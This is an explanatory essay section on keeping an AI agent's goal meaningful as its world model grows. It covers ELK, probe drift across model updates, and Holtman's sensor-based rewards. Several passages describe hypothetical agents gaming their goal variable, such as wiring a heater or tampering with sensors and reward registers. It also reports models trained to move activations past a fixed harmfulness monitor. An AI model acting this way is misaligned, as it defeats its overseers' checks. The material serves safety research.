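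Aligned AI has tried the idea with an agent too. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always in the same place during training. When the coin moves, it may go to the old place and ignore the coin. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ACE agent solved this problem and concludes that an agent can extend an underdefined goal correctly to new situations. According to Fortune (2023), the agent formed two hypotheses about its objective, to go to the lower right or to get the coin, and needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it learned the correct one. An agent can learn from the coin's new positions that the two goals differ, but it needs something else, such as a person's answer, a reward or a built-in preference for one kind of goal, to identify the one the designers wanted.

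## When the agent acts on the old variables

Even when designers have settled what a goal variable should mean, an agent's own actions can separate the variable from what it stands for. Suppose the earlier agent, which defines the pump as on when the motor current is above two amperes, measures that current in the motor's circuit. In ten years of records, the current was above that level exactly when the pump was moving water. The agent then adds variables for the wiring, which help it predict faults but also bring new actions, such as connecting a heater to the motor circuit. A heater that draws five amperes makes the variable read "on" while no water moves. The records contain no such case because nobody had a reason to connect a heater there. If the pump is broken and a heater costs less than a repair, the agent does have a reason to connect one.

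The definition hasn't changed and still fits every past observation, but it worked only as long as everyone took just the old actions. An agent with a frozen world model couldn't have formed this plan, because it would have no variable for the wiring. The variables that let an extended agent achieve more can also let it satisfy its goal variable in ways its designers never considered.

### How planning selects errors

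A readout is the function that computes a goal variable from the rest of the model. Suppose a readout scores 1,000 possible plans and judges 990 of them correctly. The other 10 are plans that fail but score higher than any plan that works. An agent that compares all 1,000 plans will pick an error every time. If it compares only a random selection, the risk depends on how many plans it considers:

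| Plans compared | Chance that the highest-scoring plan is an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 500 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The readout is equally accurate in every row. If its ten errors had been good plans scored too low, they would have done little harm, because the agent would have passed over them. A test on randomly chosen plans estimates how many errors a readout makes, but the agent's choice depends on where those errors fall in the ranking. A random sample of 100 plans would include none of the ten errors about 35% of the time.

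Research on language models also suggests that a good readout can be a poor target for action. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a concept from a network's internal activations. Steering changes the network's behaviour by altering its activations along some direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two in three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best direction for steering it in 59 of the 60 combinations tested in a sweep across layers. This is only an analogy for a planning agent, which acts on the world rather than on the network. But in both cases, how accurately a concept is read doesn't show what will happen when something acts to change the reading.

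### Fixed and retrained readouts

In a learned world model, the readout's inputs are features that change as the model keeps learning. If designers leave the readout unchanged, it ends up computing something else, because the same formula is applied to different features. Retraining it whenever the model changes keeps it matched to the features, but each version may place the concept's boundary slightly differently.

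Small shifts can add up over repeated retraining. Suppose each version learns from labels produced by the previous one and reverses a random 1% of the judgments. Successive versions agree on 99% of cases, but after 50 retrainings the latest agrees with the original on only (1 + 0.98⁵⁰)/2, or about 68%. Retraining on the original human labels each time would stop the errors from accumulating, but those labels cover only situations that people judged at the start.

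Several studies have measured how quickly probes become unreliable as language models change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models in up to 12 ways and applied the old probes unchanged, for a total of 2,520 tests. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC as a big drop. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to later models trained from them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) studied probes during continued training.

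| Change to the network | Old probe | Refitted or realigned probe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights with fewer bits | Big drop in 1.9% of tests | Rarely needed | Duan |
| Fine-tuning through small added weights | Big drop in 43–54% of tests | Realignment repaired all 111 stale probes in a further set of tests | Duan |
| Distillation or instruction tuning | AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 | Not needed | Tsatsos |
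| Reinforcement learning on code | Score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 | Score fell from 0.864 to 0.792 | *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* |
| 1,500 further training steps | Near chance | Realignment restored performance in all nine cases | *Train the Model, Not the Reader* |

Realignment needs no new labels. Researchers run the same inputs through the old and new networks, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. The fitted map serves as a projection map.

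The results vary too much to support a general rule. In Duan's tests, probes for personal information dropped sharply in 57% of cases, while probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them did so in only 8%. The unsafe-request probes used XSTest, the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's main experiment, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Yet *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest and reports a drop of 8.1 points after fine-tuning on 256 examples. Tsatsos cites a 2025 study by Shrivastava and Holtzman, who found that probes trained on base models often work on the instruction-tuned versions. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), probes from early in training kept an AUC of about 0.72 to 0.77 later on. However, those probes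 predicted whether the network would succeed at a task, which is not a concept in the usual sense.

Designers can't judge staleness by how far the features have moved, either. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between models, but the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

Refitting also can't recover information that the network no longer stores. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, refitting prevented only about half of the decline. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a training objective under which even new probes lost accuracy because the information was gone. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that, wherever the test could detect a change, post-training left information almost unchanged at the positions of the text itself. In four of six model families, however, the information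 became harder to decode at the position where the network forms its answer. A readout may therefore stay accurate longer if it reads the model's representation of the situation instead of features close to the model's output.

In these studies, nothing rewarded the network for changing the probe's reading. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) added that pressure by fine-tuning models to make a harmfulness probe read "harmless". When the probe stayed fixed, the network moved its activations across the probe's boundary and kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers refitted the probe after each training step, harmful answers became much less common. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer was harmless, but someone who wanted a refusal would not have predicted it from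 the goal.

The refitted probe kept its meaning because it always learned from the same 1,500 labelled answers. A harmful answer stays harmful even when the network represents it differently, so the old labels were still correct. But an agent that invents new plans needs labels for situations no one has judged before, and people may not be able to supply them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines what happens when people can't judge the results of a plan. It describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the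 diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly after such a trick, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere, even though the video doesn't show it.

The designers could train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". Two very different reporters would do equally well in training, because the designers can train only on cases where people know the answer. One is a direct translator, which computes the variables in a person's world model from those in the predictor's and so works as a projection map. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

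| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A robber takes it behind a convincing fake image | "No" | "Yes" | No |

If the labels contain a human mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. Even with perfect labels, the data doesn't favour the translator. An agent that maximized the simulator's answer would have a reason to create convincing fake images.

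Christiano and colleagues consider a strategy very close to conservative ontology extension. A program would search for the change to people's own world model that best improves its predictions. If variables such as "diamond" and "robber" kept their meaning, people could then use the improved model to label harder cases. The strategy could fail because the model that predicts best may contain none of the familiar variables. An agent that is only allowed to add variables would keep the familiar ones, though its laws about "diamond" may be imprecise.

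They also tried to make training favor the translator by penalizing some feature of the simulator. A penalty on complexity fails when the predictor is large enough, because the simulator's model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows. A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, but it is more promising because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a suitable set of training questions could make this advantage large enough for training to favor the translator.

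One proposal in ARC's later *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video, then reports that situation. Its answers vary as required, but they don't depend on what happened to the diamond.

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is part of a project that studied the problem in existing language models. Later work has trained networks, called activation oracles, to read the activations of other networks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about blind spots that these oracles develop for particular concepts after fine-tuning. Linear probes could still identify which of five concepts a network was concealing, even under prompts and training conditions that the probes hadn't been trained on. The information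 was present, so an oracle's failure to report a concept is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent it.

Tsatsos's probes had a fault that resembles the human simulator's. They flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound harmful, so they partly respond to how a prompt sounds. On prompts from new sources, their AUC was 0.03 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. This suggests they also used some information beyond the wording, but not enough to be reliable when the wording is misleading.

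### Whether a program could extend the concept by itself

ARC's report prompted an informal argument that no program could safely carry human concepts into new situations after learning from a limited set of easy cases. The argument imagines an automated ontology identifier, a program that takes a predictor and a set of correctly labelled easy cases and produces a reporter. The reporter must satisfy two conditions:

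- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- Generalization: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Because a safe reporter's "yes" is always right, the designers can add the new case to the easy set and run the program again. If the true answer is "yes" in 900 further cases, and the program finds at least one of them each round, it will find them all in at most 900 rounds, and every remaining case is a "no". A program that generalizes only modestly in each round could therefore answer the question for every case.

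This conclusion seems too strong because some answers depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might label the dog "healthy". A diamond turned into its mirror image would be as good as before. To treat the two differently, the program would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the easy cases contain only factual answers. By this argument, the program would also need information about human values to determine when to stop extending a concept.

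The argument isn't a proof, because it assumes that designers can always find a predictor whose internal computations are useful for the next case, and it doesn't show that the process reaches a complete answer in general. Critics add that the question need not have an answer in every case. A reporter could output "ambiguous" if someone grinds the diamond to dust, and the planner could look for a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. Another reply is that the assumption of success in every round becomes less plausible as the cases grow to include unclear ones, so a strange conclusion is unsurprising. The process might also stop at a limited set of cases that follow safely from the examples.

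These replies work well for the diamond. An agent that guards it only needs to find one good plan that it can recognize, not classify every arrangement of carbon atoms. They work less well for the dog, because the reporter would have to detect that a healthy-looking animal is an unclear case. Concept extrapolation, described in the previous section, has the same problem when nobody has seen the cases that would distinguish two meanings.

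### Goals stated in sensor readings

Koen Holtman, who designs safety mechanisms for AI agents, proposed avoiding concepts such as "diamond" altogether. Under his rule, the reward function may refer only to those symbols in the model that every later model keeps. These symbols must stand for readings from the agent's physical sensors or commands to its actuators. The agent may change the rest of its model freely.

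*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes how to anchor the sensor symbols. One function, sr, extracts the readings from a real state, and another, srp, extracts the predicted readings from a state of the agent's model. The two sets of readings must be approximately equal before and after any action in any situation. The reward function uses only the output of srp, so the rest of the model can be almost impossible to interpret.

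Agreement with past data isn't enough to establish this. A model could store every past situation with its outcome in a huge table and ignore the agent's choice of action. It would match the records but be useless for planning. Holtman expects a preference for compact models to rule out most such models, especially when the data comes from random actions.

The rule keeps the goal meaningful when the agent changes models, because a sensor reading is defined in every model the agent can adopt. But de Blanc had already objected to goals of this type, arguing that a designer cares about changes in the world, and that any signal the agent processes "is only a proxy for these external changes" and the agent may manipulate it.

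Holtman accepts that the gap exists. In his example, an agent's reward is the paperclip count that a sensor sends to the input registers of the agent's computer. The agent can raise this number by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or writing directly to the registers. It can plan the last two once its model represents the hardware accurately enough. Even a 1% chance of writing an enormous number to the registers could then give a higher expected reward than making as many paperclips as possible.

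His countermeasures change the incentives. Designers can cap the reward for each step at M, a high estimate of what honest production could achieve. The agent can then gain at most B = M/(1 − γ) in total from tampering, where γ is the discount factor. With M = 5,000 and γ = 0.99, B is 500,000. Burglar sensors around the counter and the computer could trigger a penalty of 200B for any breach. A plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection would gain at most B but carry an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200B = 2B, so the agent would reject it.

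A very large penalty may lead the agent to use resources to defend the protected area, possibly harming bystanders. Holtman suggests adding a decoy, a button that offers more reward than tampering and is easier to reach. If the agent finds a way past the sensors, it should press the button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. All these measures depend on the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will leave the computer intact, the agent may damage the computer without intending to tamper.

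De Blanc's objection becomes more serious as the agent learns. Holtman's rule gives a simple factory robot a clear goal that engineers can test, and if the robot has no model of its own wiring, it can't plan to alter its registers. A conservative extension that adds the wiring to the robot's model removes this protection while leaving the goal unchanged. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that designers can keep up with the agent by adding sensors, since a capable enough system might defeat them all.

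The alternative is a goal variable for the paperclips themselves, which gives no reward for altering the counter if the readout is correct. But the designers can't check that variable directly against the world, the way they can check predicted sensor readings against actual ones. For a capable agent, it seems better to state the goal in terms of the paperclips and use the sensors to test the readout, provided the agent gains nothing from the test results.

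### Checks before accepting a new variable

Designers could require a new variable to pass several checks before the agent uses it in plans.

| Check | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| The old states all remain possible, and the goal's definition gives a value in every new state the map covers | A definition that fits the records but fails under new actions |
| Changing the new variable while holding the goal variables fixed leaves utility unchanged | A change in what the goal variables track |
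| The readout agrees with people on randomly chosen new situations | Rare errors with very high scores |
| People find no fault in the highest-scoring plans from a full search | Faults that people can't see, and plans that only a stronger search would find |
| The readout is correct after engineers change the real system, for example by switching off the pump | Changes that nobody thinks of, or that are too dangerous to try |
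| Predicted sensor readings match real ones after random actions | Tampering with the sensors, whose effects the model may predict perfectly |
| A second readout, trained separately on the same labels, agrees about the chosen plan | Errors that both readouts learned from the labels |

The search check deals most directly with the way planning selects errors. In the example with 1,000 plans, a person who examined only the highest-scoring plan would be looking at one of the ten errors, while a random sample of 100 could easily miss them all. Designers would have to repeat the check after each addition, because two variables that are harmless separately may together make a new plan possible. They would also have to repeat it after improving the planner, even if the model stays the same.

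The heater would pass the first two checks, and probably the random test as well. Switching off the pump would not expose it either, since the current would fall to zero as expected. The search check would catch it if the person reading the plan asked why a heater was on the motor circuit. If the plan consisted of thousands of small wiring changes, the reader might see only that the pump was due to be on.
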